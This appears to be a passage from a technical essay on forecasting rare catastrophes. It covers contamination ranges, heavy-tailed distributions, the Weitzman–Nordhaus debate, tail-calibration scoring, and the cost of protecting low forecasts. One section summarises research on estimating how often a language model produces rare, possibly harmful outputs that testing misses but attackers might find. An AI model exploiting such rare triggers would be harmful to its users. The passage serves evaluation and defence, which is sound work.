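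Suppose 99 measurements closely follow a standard normal distribution and the hundredth is 10. Fitting a normal distribution with the log score gives a standard deviation of 1.41 and a 1 in 4,000 chance of a value above 5. With β = 0.5, the outlier has practically no weight, so the standard deviation stays at about 1 and the chance of a value above 5 is 3 in 10 million. If the outlier came from a faulty sensor, the robust estimate is better. If it was real, 1 in 100 measurements exceeded 5, so both estimates are far too low, and the robust one is about 800 times lower than the other.

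### A range instead of a single number

A catastrophe forecaster can apply the contamination model to the prediction instead of the data. Suppose an agency gives the forecaster's distribution a weight of 99% and knows nothing about the remaining 1%. The unknown distribution H could give the catastrophe any probability from 0 to 1, so the forecast p becomes a range:

from (1−ε)p to (1−ε)p + ε.

For the working estimate and ε = 0.01, this range is 0.000099 to 0.0101. Uniform mixing gives the middle, and worst-case claims about software reliability use the top.

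The range shows which decisions depend on the doubt. If a safeguard costs less than 0.000099 of the loss it would prevent, the planner should buy it whatever H is. If it costs more than 0.0101 of the loss, the planner should not. Between these limits, which differ by a factor of about 100, the choice depends on H and the planner needs another rule.

Publishing both ends of the range also keeps the difference between hazards visible. If the forecaster puts a hazard at 1 in a million, the range is 0.00000099 to 0.010001. Its top is almost the same as the top of the range for the working estimate, but its bottom is 100 times lower.

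A range this wide is hard to prove wrong, because it allows an average of anywhere from 0.1 to 10 events over 1,000 such forecasts. The range also depends on ε, which nobody knows. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers its upper end to 0.0011. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* says that valid inference requires modeling the contamination, but that people commonly use the formulas for clean normal data.

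### Distributions with heavier tails

A forecaster estimating a quantity can replace the normal distribution with one whose tails shrink more slowly, usually Student's t distribution. Lowering its degrees of freedom makes the tails heavier. With 4 degrees of freedom, the chance of landing more than five scale units above the center is about 4 in 1,000, compared with 3 in 10 million for the normal distribution. The chance of landing more than one unit above rises only from 16% to 19%.

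Most of the increase comes from the t distribution's shape, since its chance of exceeding five of its own standard deviations is still about 1 in 950. The rest comes from its greater overall width, with a standard deviation of 1.41 scale units.

Fitting a t distribution to data can limit the influence of outliers while still allowing for more of them. With four degrees of freedom, an observation at distance x from the center pulls on the estimated center in proportion to x/(4 + x²). The pull is strongest at two units, so an observation 10 units away has less pull than one 2 units away. The fitted distribution still gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that a new value will fall more than 10 units above the center, compared with less than 1 in 10²³ under the normal distribution.

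### Weitzman's argument about unknown spread

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning also produces heavy tails when a forecaster doesn't know how widely a quantity varies. Suppose the quantity is normal with a known mean, but the forecaster has to learn its standard deviation from n observations. With the usual neutral prior, the prediction for the next value is a t distribution with n degrees of freedom, so four observations give the distribution above. With 30 observations, the chance of exceeding five scale units is still about 40 times the normal figure, and with 100 it is about four times.

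Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how this can affect a cost-benefit calculation. If C is future consumption as a fraction of today's, economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption.

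Let Y be the logarithm of C. As Y falls, the value of an extra unit, e^(−ηY), grows exponentially. If Y is normal with a known spread, the probability of very low values shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows, so the average value is finite. If the spread is uncertain, the probability shrinks only as a power of the distance from the mean. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite. More observations make the probability shrink faster, but with any finite number of them it still shrinks only as a power. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should be willing to give up nearly everything to reduce the risk.

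He did not recommend that. To get a finite answer, he assumed that consumption can't fall below a small fraction D of today's level, at which society in effect dies. He derived D from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own end. For one person, λ is around 100 times yearly consumption, which gives D = 0.01 when η = 2. He thought λ might be much higher for civilization as a whole. A λ of 1,000 gives D = 0.001.

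With η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of such an end is

λq / (1 + λq).

Weitzman's example has λ = 1,000 and q = 0.005, which gives 83%. Lowering λ to 100 gives 33%. For the working estimate, λ = 1,000 gives 9.1% and λ = 100 gives 1.0%. At the top of the estimate's contamination range, the same values of λ give 91% and 50%. Uncertainty about the value of civilization matters here about as much as uncertainty about the probability.

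### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His fuller draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), disputes the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰, or 10 to the power of minus one million. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

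Nordhaus also objected that a heavy tail makes the average infinite only if the probability shrinks slowly compared with how fast the harm grows. To test this, he collected data on falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The chance of output dropping below a fraction c of its earlier level shrank roughly as c to the power of 4.2. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. He reasoned that with an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the average to be infinite, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

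That threshold is too high by one. Nordhaus's exponents describe the cumulative probability, so the average becomes infinite once η reaches the exponent itself. For the largest falls, the threshold is about 2.4, not far above the 2 that Weitzman used. The most extreme points in the data all come from Liberia's economic collapse. A robust fit would discount them, although they are the best evidence in the collection of how bad things can get.

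Nordhaus's third objection is that physics may limit how large the uncertain quantity can be. Weitzman had assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called crude. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. With an upper limit on warming, the average is finite. Weitzman had already considered such a limit in his article and argued that the harm at those temperatures would still be almost unbounded for practical purposes.

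In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his climate model. The model's moderate recommendations therefore depend on a function that may give absurd answers for extreme losses. Nordhaus's published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

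Other critics noted that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean that society should save everything. A guaranteed reserve would keep future consumption above zero, so the best amount to save is finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that nobody can guarantee a reserve against a climate catastrophe. If spending only makes extreme warming less likely, the infinity can return, as it does in one of his examples for any η above 1.5. Of the criticisms he examined, he found only those aimed at the utility function convincing.

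### How much depends on the cap

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposed a limit on how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. He compared two distributions for warming, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of at least 20°C, and the fat-tailed one gives 1.7%. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1+T) of its original level. With η = 2, and with the value of an extra unit held constant beyond a chosen loss, the two distributions give these averages, where 1 is the value of a unit today:

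| Loss of consumption at which the cap applies | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13 | Infinite |

The fat tail justifies slightly less spending than the thin one with a cap at 90%, as Pindyck warned could happen, but far more with a cap at 99.9%. This supports Weitzman's reply that cutting off the tail removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on where you cut.

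Surveys of what people would pay may not be enough to set the cap. Millner shows that even if every person's utility function is bounded, society's total can be unbounded, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate it.

The expected loss is finite when an estimate covers a single, specified AI catastrophe. If the loss is L, the contamination range puts the expected loss between 0.000099L and 0.0101L. The expected loss can become infinite again if "catastrophe" covers everything from a thousand deaths to extinction, because the planner then has to average over sizes that nobody has observed. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers that might be comparable to climate change, though he thought climate change more worrying. His theorem matters most where both data and prior knowledge are scarce, as they are for AI catastrophes, much more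 than for asteroid impacts.

Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether a decision depends on the tail, using the example of how far from a fault line to allow building. A planner first considers only earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%, then includes those with a chance of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the best distance stays near 100 meters, the rarest earthquakes hardly matter. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters, the planner can't calculate a best distance until someone decides how large a loss to count.

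## Measuring and training calibration in the tail

If the best distance from a fault line keeps growing as a planner counts rarer earthquakes, the decision depends on the tail of the forecast, so the planner needs to know whether that tail is right. People usually judge a forecast by its average score, but a forecast can score very well and still have a badly wrong tail.

### Why a good score can't certify a tail

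Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that this weakness affects every proper scoring rule. Their argument uses mixing. Let G be the true distribution and F a distribution with a heavier tail, and let the forecast be

(1−λ)G + λF.

As λ shrinks toward zero, this forecast's expected score approaches the best possible score. But however small λ is, nearly all the probability far enough into the tail still comes from F, so the forecast keeps F's heavy tail.

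Mixing in another distribution with weight λ worsens the expected log score by at most −ln(1−λ), as with uniform mixing. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts a standard normal distribution, then mixes in 0.1% of a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The expected score worsens by at most 0.001 nats, while the forecast probability of a value above 10 rises from less than 1 in 10²³ to about 3 in 10 million.

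The opposite mistake, reporting the plain normal distribution when the mixture is true, is more dangerous for a planner. By the same algebra, the scoring penalty for this mistake is at most λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between F and G, which here is 0.00024 nats. Almost any other difference between two forecasters would affect their scores more.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) showed that using several scores at once doesn't help. Asking forecasters directly how heavy the tail is doesn't help either. Any score for that question would have to rate "heavy" above "light" whenever the true distribution contained any share of the heavy-tailed distribution F, however small. But expected scores change gradually with that share, so "light" would still get the better expected score when the share was small enough.

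These results concern the tail's ultimate shape. But at a fixed threshold, such as a million deaths, the forecast is the probability of a yes-or-no event, and a strictly proper score favors the correct probability on average. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high percentiles are also easier to score than the tail's ultimate shape. The remaining difficulty is the amount of data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

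In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained the same neural network 100 times to forecast British wind speeds, changing only the randomness in training. The 100 networks had similar average scores and overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly off. A developer who picked a network by its average score would therefore be leaving its tail calibration more or less to chance.

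### The forecaster's dilemma

An obvious remedy is to score forecasters only on the cases where something extreme happened, as the public often does. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the town. The scientists won their appeal in 2015.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show why this is a mistake. Each outcome is the sum of a knowable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster uses the knowable part correctly. The unconditional forecaster ignores it and always gives the long-run distribution. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), where lower is better.

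| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When only the highest outcomes are counted, the extremist scores better than the perfect forecast. In most of those cases the noise happened to be large and positive, which nobody could have foreseen. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast was centered on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

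Scoring only the extreme cases multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, which makes a proper score improper. If the true density is g and the weight is w, the report with the best expected score is proportional to w × g. A forecaster whom the public judges only on outcomes above a threshold therefore gets the best expected score by putting all their probability above it, or by reporting 100% if the forecast is for a yes-or-no catastrophe.

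The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases when enough of the outcome was predictable. Catastrophes are usually hard to predict, so the forecasters people praise after a disaster may just be those who always predict one.

Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold z. The weighted version counts some thresholds more than others:

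∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was at or below z and 0 otherwise. With w(z) = 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast for extreme values, but it still includes every case. On a day when nothing extreme happens, the penalty is the integral of (1 − F(z))² over z above r, so every false alarm worsens the extremist's score. This restores the correct ranking, as the last column of the table shows.

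A score with zero weight below r gives two forecasts the same value if they agree above r, so developers often add it to an ordinary score. It also has the Brier score's weakness at small probabilities. The perfect and unconditional forecasters differ by only 0.001 in the last column.

Weighting doesn't extract more information from the data either. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal forecast with a t distribution of the same variance, and set the sample size so that about five outcomes fell beyond the threshold. When the threshold was far out in the tail, tests using the ordinary log score identified the correct forecast much more often than tests using weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, explains why. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their total log scores over all the data. Weighted scores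 are more useful when every forecast is somewhat wrong and the user cares most about errors in the tail.

### Tail calibration, step by step

Scores compare forecasters with one another. Tail calibration is a check on a single forecaster, which asks whether probabilities in the extreme region match what happens there. Allen and colleagues build their definition on a simple identity. For a high threshold t,

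P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given Y > t).

The two factors are how often outcomes exceed the threshold and by how much. Allen and colleagues call these occurrence and severity.

The occurrence check divides the number of outcomes that exceeded t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. A calibrated forecaster's ratio should be close to 1. If the probabilities add up to 80 and 120 exceedances happen, the ratio is 1.5, so the forecasts were too low by a third.

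To check severity, take each case where the outcome y exceeded t and calculate

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

One way to check calibration in the tail is to compute, for each event above a threshold, the share of such events that the forecaster expected to be smaller. If a forecaster gave a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 15 mm, and 15 mm fell, the value for a 10 mm threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too light.

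Strict tail calibration requires both checks to hold in the limit, as the threshold t approaches the largest possible outcome. In practice, the analyst has to choose a threshold high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave some data above it.

A forecaster can pass either the occurrence check or the severity check and fail the other. A forecaster who gives every level above the threshold one-tenth of its true probability gets severity right, because the factor of ten cancels, but has an occurrence ratio of 10. A forecaster who is right on average but wrong about which cases are dangerous expects the correct total number of exceedances but fails on severity, because when a very large outcome arrives, the forecast for that day usually allowed only for a small one.

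A forecaster can pass the ordinary calibration check and still be miscalibrated in the tail, because errors in different parts of a distribution can cancel. Forecasts that pass both the ordinary and tail checks may still not be useful, since a forecaster who always quotes the long-run distribution passes both without distinguishing dangerous days from safe ones. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the checks within groups of similar cases and preferring the forecaster who stays calibrated in the finest groups.

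For a yes-or-no event such as the one in the working estimate, only the occurrence check applies, and it requires many forecasts. With 10,000 forecasts of 1 in 10,000, one event is expected, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a ratio of observed to expected events of 0 about 37% of the time and 2 or more about 26% of the time. Measuring the ratio to within about 20% takes about 25 events, or 250,000 forecasts.

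### Rain in central Europe

Weather services have enough data to try this. Allen and colleagues used 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts from 2017 and 2018 for 112 stations in central Europe. They set thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past measurements.

Each raw forecast consisted of 51 runs of a weather model. These forecasts were badly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. If the wettest run predicted 12 mm of rain, the forecast gave zero probability to anything more. Smoothing the runs into a continuous curve improved the tail but seemed to make overall calibration worse.

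Two statistical corrections did better overall. Both adjust the center and spread of the forecast, but one assumes a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was far too light. The GEV forecasts stayed close to calibrated at all three thresholds. A weather service that chose between them by average CRPS would have picked the version that is less reliable for heavy rain.

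The GEV version's results were more mixed in formal tests than in the plots. The severity test rejected it at 5 mm and 10 mm but not at 15 mm, where the p-value was 0.83. The occurrence test gave p-values of 0.59 at 5 mm, 0.13 at 10 mm and 0.04 at 15 mm, the last just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Both tests assume that cases are independent, but one storm can soak many stations, so they probably exaggerate the evidence against the GEV version. The other three methods failed both tests at 10 mm and 15 mm, with p-values near zero.

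About 400 of the measurements would exceed the 15 mm threshold. The same dataset would contain about eight examples of an event as rare as the working estimate implies.

### Penalizing a bad tail during training

Once developers can measure tail calibration, they can also train for it. Wessel and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

average CRPS + γ × penalty,

where γ sets how much the penalty counts. One version of the penalty was the threshold-weighted CRPS. Another measured tail miscalibration directly, by multiplying the sorted severity values by the occurrence ratio and averaging their distance from the evenly spaced values that a calibrated forecaster would produce.

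If the model can represent the true distribution, neither penalty changes the best answer, because the true distribution already minimizes both parts of the loss. Real models are never that flexible, so the penalty determines where they make errors.

Wessel and colleagues forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020, tested on the following 15 months, and set the threshold at 12.5 meters per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They tried a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs the center and spread of a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that produces samples without assuming a distributional shape. Trained in the ordinary way, all three were poorly calibrated in the tail, although a few of the 100 neural networks did reasonably well.

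The table gives the change from ordinary training at γ = 5. Positive numbers mean improvement. For the two kinds of network, the figures compare averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Penalty | Overall accuracy (CRPS) | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | Tail miscalibration | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
| Statistical model | Weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
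| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |

The weighted score improved tail calibration by almost half in every model and reduced overall accuracy by at most 0.15%. The direct penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the three models but did more harm to overall performance. The two penalties have different units, so γ = 5 doesn't put equal emphasis on them, and a smaller γ might have reduced the harm from the direct penalty. The 187% figure also makes that harm look larger than it was, because the statistical model's overall calibration error was small to begin with. The absolute improvement in the tail was larger than the absolute loss elsewhere.

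The neural network's 2% gain is an average over runs with very different results. The direct penalty helped most in the runs with the worst tails and slightly harmed some whose tails were already good. It also made the 100 networks' tails much more alike, which would help a developer who can train only one network.

The direct penalty improved calibration in the tail but made forecasts there less accurate, worsening the threshold-weighted CRPS by 0.7% to 2.0% in all three models. When Wessel and colleagues penalized only errors in severity, the severity values improved but every other measure became much worse, because the model was not penalized for getting the number of extreme events wrong.

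All of this requires training cases that exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 12.5 meters per second, one observation in 40 is extreme. At the rate of the working estimate, a training set of 10,000 cases would contain one extreme event on average, and a penalty based on that set would mostly fit that one event.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how likely a language model is to produce a particular output when its input is random. In this setting, researchers can know a tiny probability almost exactly and still make it hard to estimate. Their concern is that a model may behave badly on inputs too rare for any test to find, then receive such inputs once millions of people use it or attackers search for them.

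Wu and Hilton's models are small transformers with one, two or four layers, which always output the highest-ranked next token (a word or word fragment). The inputs come from eight random sources, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each source and model, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and counted how often the model output each token. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and tested how well several methods could estimate those probabilities using only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, simple sampling would produce the most common of these tokens less than once on average and the rarest almost never.

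Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input that triggers the token is 10,000 times more common in the new source, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. The method is unbiased, but it works only if some of the sampled inputs trigger the token.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability that a model will output a target token, without needing to find an input that produces it. It records the model's internal activations on 65,536 random inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial activations that would produce the target token. The method's weak point is that it assumes the two parts are independent, which doesn't follow from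 their being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by QLD. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat giving every token the same estimate. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods like QLD because some triggers are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but treating the output as random would still give an estimate of that output's probability.

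### The Itakura–Saito loss

To compare these methods, Wu and Hilton needed a loss that takes small probabilities seriously. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, so mistaking 1 in a billion for 1 in 10 billion counts as much as mistaking 1 in 1,000 for 1 in 10,000. It is larger for underestimates: an estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. For a factor of 100, the losses are 94 and 3.6.

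The loss is proper, so an estimator who is unsure of p does best to report the average of its possible values, weighted by their probability. Squared error on the log scale also depends only on ratios, but the best report under it would be the geometric average, which can be far lower.

An estimate of zero makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimates x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. For small probabilities, raising x to a power c below 1 has the same effect as tempering, and adding b sets a minimum, as uniform mixing does. They could fit both corrections for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000 because they knew the true values.

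### A loss with an adjustable lean

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody could fit that correction in real use. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite at zero without changing the estimates. It uses the weight function

ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

and the loss is the integral of ω(t)|t − p| over t between p and q. The small shift ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0. Without the shift, α = 0 gives half the squared error, and α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

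The exponent α controls whether the loss leans against underestimates or overestimates. With ε = 0, write the estimate as a multiple of p and take out the common factor p^(2−α). An estimate m times too high then costs

∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, from 1 to m,

and, after substituting 1/u for u, one m times too low costs

∫ (u − 1) u^(α−3) du, from 1 to m.

The two are equal when −α = α − 3, which gives α = 1.5. Above 1.5 the underestimate incurs the larger penalty, and below it the overestimate does.

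| α | Cost of an estimate 10 times too high | Cost of an estimate 10 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

For small probabilities, the log score behaves like α = 1, so it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 10% worsens the expected log score by 0.071 nats, while reporting 0.1% worsens it by only 0.014. For a forecaster who measures errors in factors of ten, the log score therefore protects less against underestimates than one might expect from its unlimited penalty.

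With the shift, the penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but still large. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, about 3 × 10⁻¹³, the penalty is about 3,000 for calling a 1-in-a-billion output impossible and about 30 million for a 1-in-100,000 output. These numbers depend mostly on ε, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

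### How the penalty changes the winner

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, copies them back up to 2,000 and moves the copies at random. It repeats this until the target token scores highest, then multiplies together the shares that survived each round. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The random moves follow a t distribution fitted to real activations. In tuning, a normal distribution gave a loss about five times higher in the median comparison.

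Which method is best depends on α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS, because the loss then penalizes underestimates heavily and QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is more accurate on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low.

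Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for routine comparisons of methods. They suggest 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, with extra weight on the rarest events. An auditor should choose these settings before seeing the results, because someone who prefers a particular estimator could otherwise pick the α that favors it.

Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2) so that equal ratios count equally at every level of rarity. This multiplier can distort the report of an estimator who is unsure of p, as outcome weights do in the forecaster's dilemma. They argue that it can't distort anyone's report because it doesn't depend on the estimate, but this assumes that the estimator knows p. If p is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the report with the lowest expected loss is 1 in 10,000 at α = 1.5, about 1 in 200 at α = 2 and about 1 in 100 at α = 3. Only the report at α = 2,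 where the multiplier is 1, equals the average probability.

### When nobody knows the true probability

Every comparison of these methods used true probabilities estimated from billions of runs, and even those estimates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Repeated runs can also supply true probabilities for simulated worlds such as those in ForecastBench-Sim, but not for real-world events.

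The tests also cover only single tokens from small models fed random text. Parulekar and Liu mention newer work that comes closer to real use. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value theory to forecast how often a harmful behavior will appear in deployment, based on a much smaller test. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question by sampling from a version of the model they deliberately made unsafe.

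The planner doesn't know the true probability for the working estimate, but can rewrite the Itakura–Saito loss to use only outcomes. The rewritten loss is ln q + y/q, where q is the estimate and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On average, it equals the original loss apart from a term that doesn't depend on the estimate. But at q = 1 in 10,000, a single event adds 10,000 to the total, so the result depends almost entirely on whether one occurred. If none did, a forecaster whose estimates are too low still scores better than one whose estimates are right, as under the log and Brier scores.

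## How much sharpness protection costs

Nobody knows the true rate behind a forecast of 1 in 10,000, but we can assume several rates and calculate how each method would do. Suppose a forecaster answers 10,000 independent questions and gives each event a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is also 1 in 10,000, about one event will happen. If it is 1 in 1,000, about ten will happen, and if it is 1 in 100, about a hundred.

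An agency can leave these forecasts unchanged, mix them with a uniform distribution at ε = 0.01, or temper them with T = 2. Under each option, all 10,000 questions have the same probability, so scoring them takes only two penalties, one for questions where the catastrophe happens and one for questions where it doesn't.

| Method | Forecast becomes | Log penalty if the event happens | Log penalty if it doesn't |
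|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 9.2103 | 0.000100 |
| Mixing | 0.5099% | 5.2787 | 0.005112 |
| Tempering | 0.9901% | 4.6151 | 0.009951 |

The expected total is the number of events times the first penalty, plus the number of non-events times the second. For mixing at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it is

10 × 5.2787 + 9,990 × 0.005112 = 52.8 + 51.1 = 103.9 nats.

The same sum gives the other totals. The last row shows the best possible result, from someone who knows the true rate.

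| Method | True rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 93.1 | 922.0 |
| Mixing, ε = 0.01 | 56.4 | 103.9 | 578.5 |
| Tempering, T = 2 | 104.1 | 145.6 | 560.0 |
| Forecasting the true rate | 10.2 | 79.1 | 560.0 |

If the forecaster was right, mixing multiplies the loss by more than five and tempering by ten. In the middle column, the unprotected forecast still has the lowest total loss of the three methods, even though the forecaster was too low by a factor of ten. Protection reduces the loss only in the last column, by about 340 to 360 nats. Tempering scores almost perfectly there only because T = 2 happens to turn 0.01% into 0.99%.

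### The break-even rate

With mixing, the agency loses 0.0050 nats on every question where nothing happens, or about 50 nats for the whole set, and gains 3.93 nats for each event. Mixing improves the agency's total score if at least 13 events happen.

To find the break-even rate in general, write p for the original forecast, q for the protected one and r for the true rate. The two have the same expected log score when

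r ln(q/p) = (1−r) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

For small probabilities the right-hand side is close to q − p, so

r ≈ (q − p) / ln(q/p).

With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.0051, the break-even rate is 0.0050/3.93, or about 0.13%. Mixing therefore improves the expected log score only if events happen more than about 13 times as often as the forecaster said. For tempering, the break-even rate is 0.21%, or 21 times the stated value.

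An agency that is unsure of the true rate can use its average belief in place of r, because the expected loss is linear in r. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the forecasts are right and a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 100. The average is 0.109%, just under the break-even rate, and the expected total loss is 101.4 nats without protection and 108.6 with mixing at ε = 0.01. Mixing at ε = 0.002 lowers the total to 85.2. An agency with substantial doubts about its forecaster can therefore benefit from protecting the forecasts, but still expect a larger loss than with no protection if it uses ε = 0.01.

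These are averages, but a real set of questions resolves only once. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, suggest putting a confidence interval around the difference between two scores and declaring a winner only if the interval excludes zero. In their example, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 map cells a 1 in 1,000 probability of an earthquake, and the other gives each cell a third of that. The higher forecast wins if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, the lower one wins if fewer than two do, and neither wins if the number is from two to 12.

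A 95% interval of this kind favors the raw forecast if five or fewer events occur across the 10,000 questions, and the mixed forecast if 21 or more do. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 93% chance that the count will be from 6 to 20, so even 10,000 resolved questions would usually fail to show whether mixing had helped.

### Why the score changes the verdict

Under the Brier score, the expected loss depends on the squared distance between the forecast and the true rate, so the break-even rate is the midpoint between p and q. For mixing, that is 0.26%, twice the break-even rate under the log score. The break-even rate is far lower under the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on ratios and penalizes underestimates heavily.

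| Score | Mixing pays above | Tempering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito | 0.040% (4 times the forecast) | 0.046% (5 times) |
| Log | 0.13% (13 times) | 0.21% (21 times) |
| Brier | 0.26% (26 times) | 0.50% (50 times) |

All three scores are proper, so the true rate is the forecast that scores best on average under each of them. But they can rank two wrong forecasts differently, and an agency choosing between a raw forecast and a protected one is nearly always choosing between two wrong forecasts. If the true rate is 0.26%, the raw and mixed forecasts are equally far from it. They then tie on average under the Brier score, while the forecast closer to 50% does better under the log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that this holds for any two forecasts equally far from the true rate.

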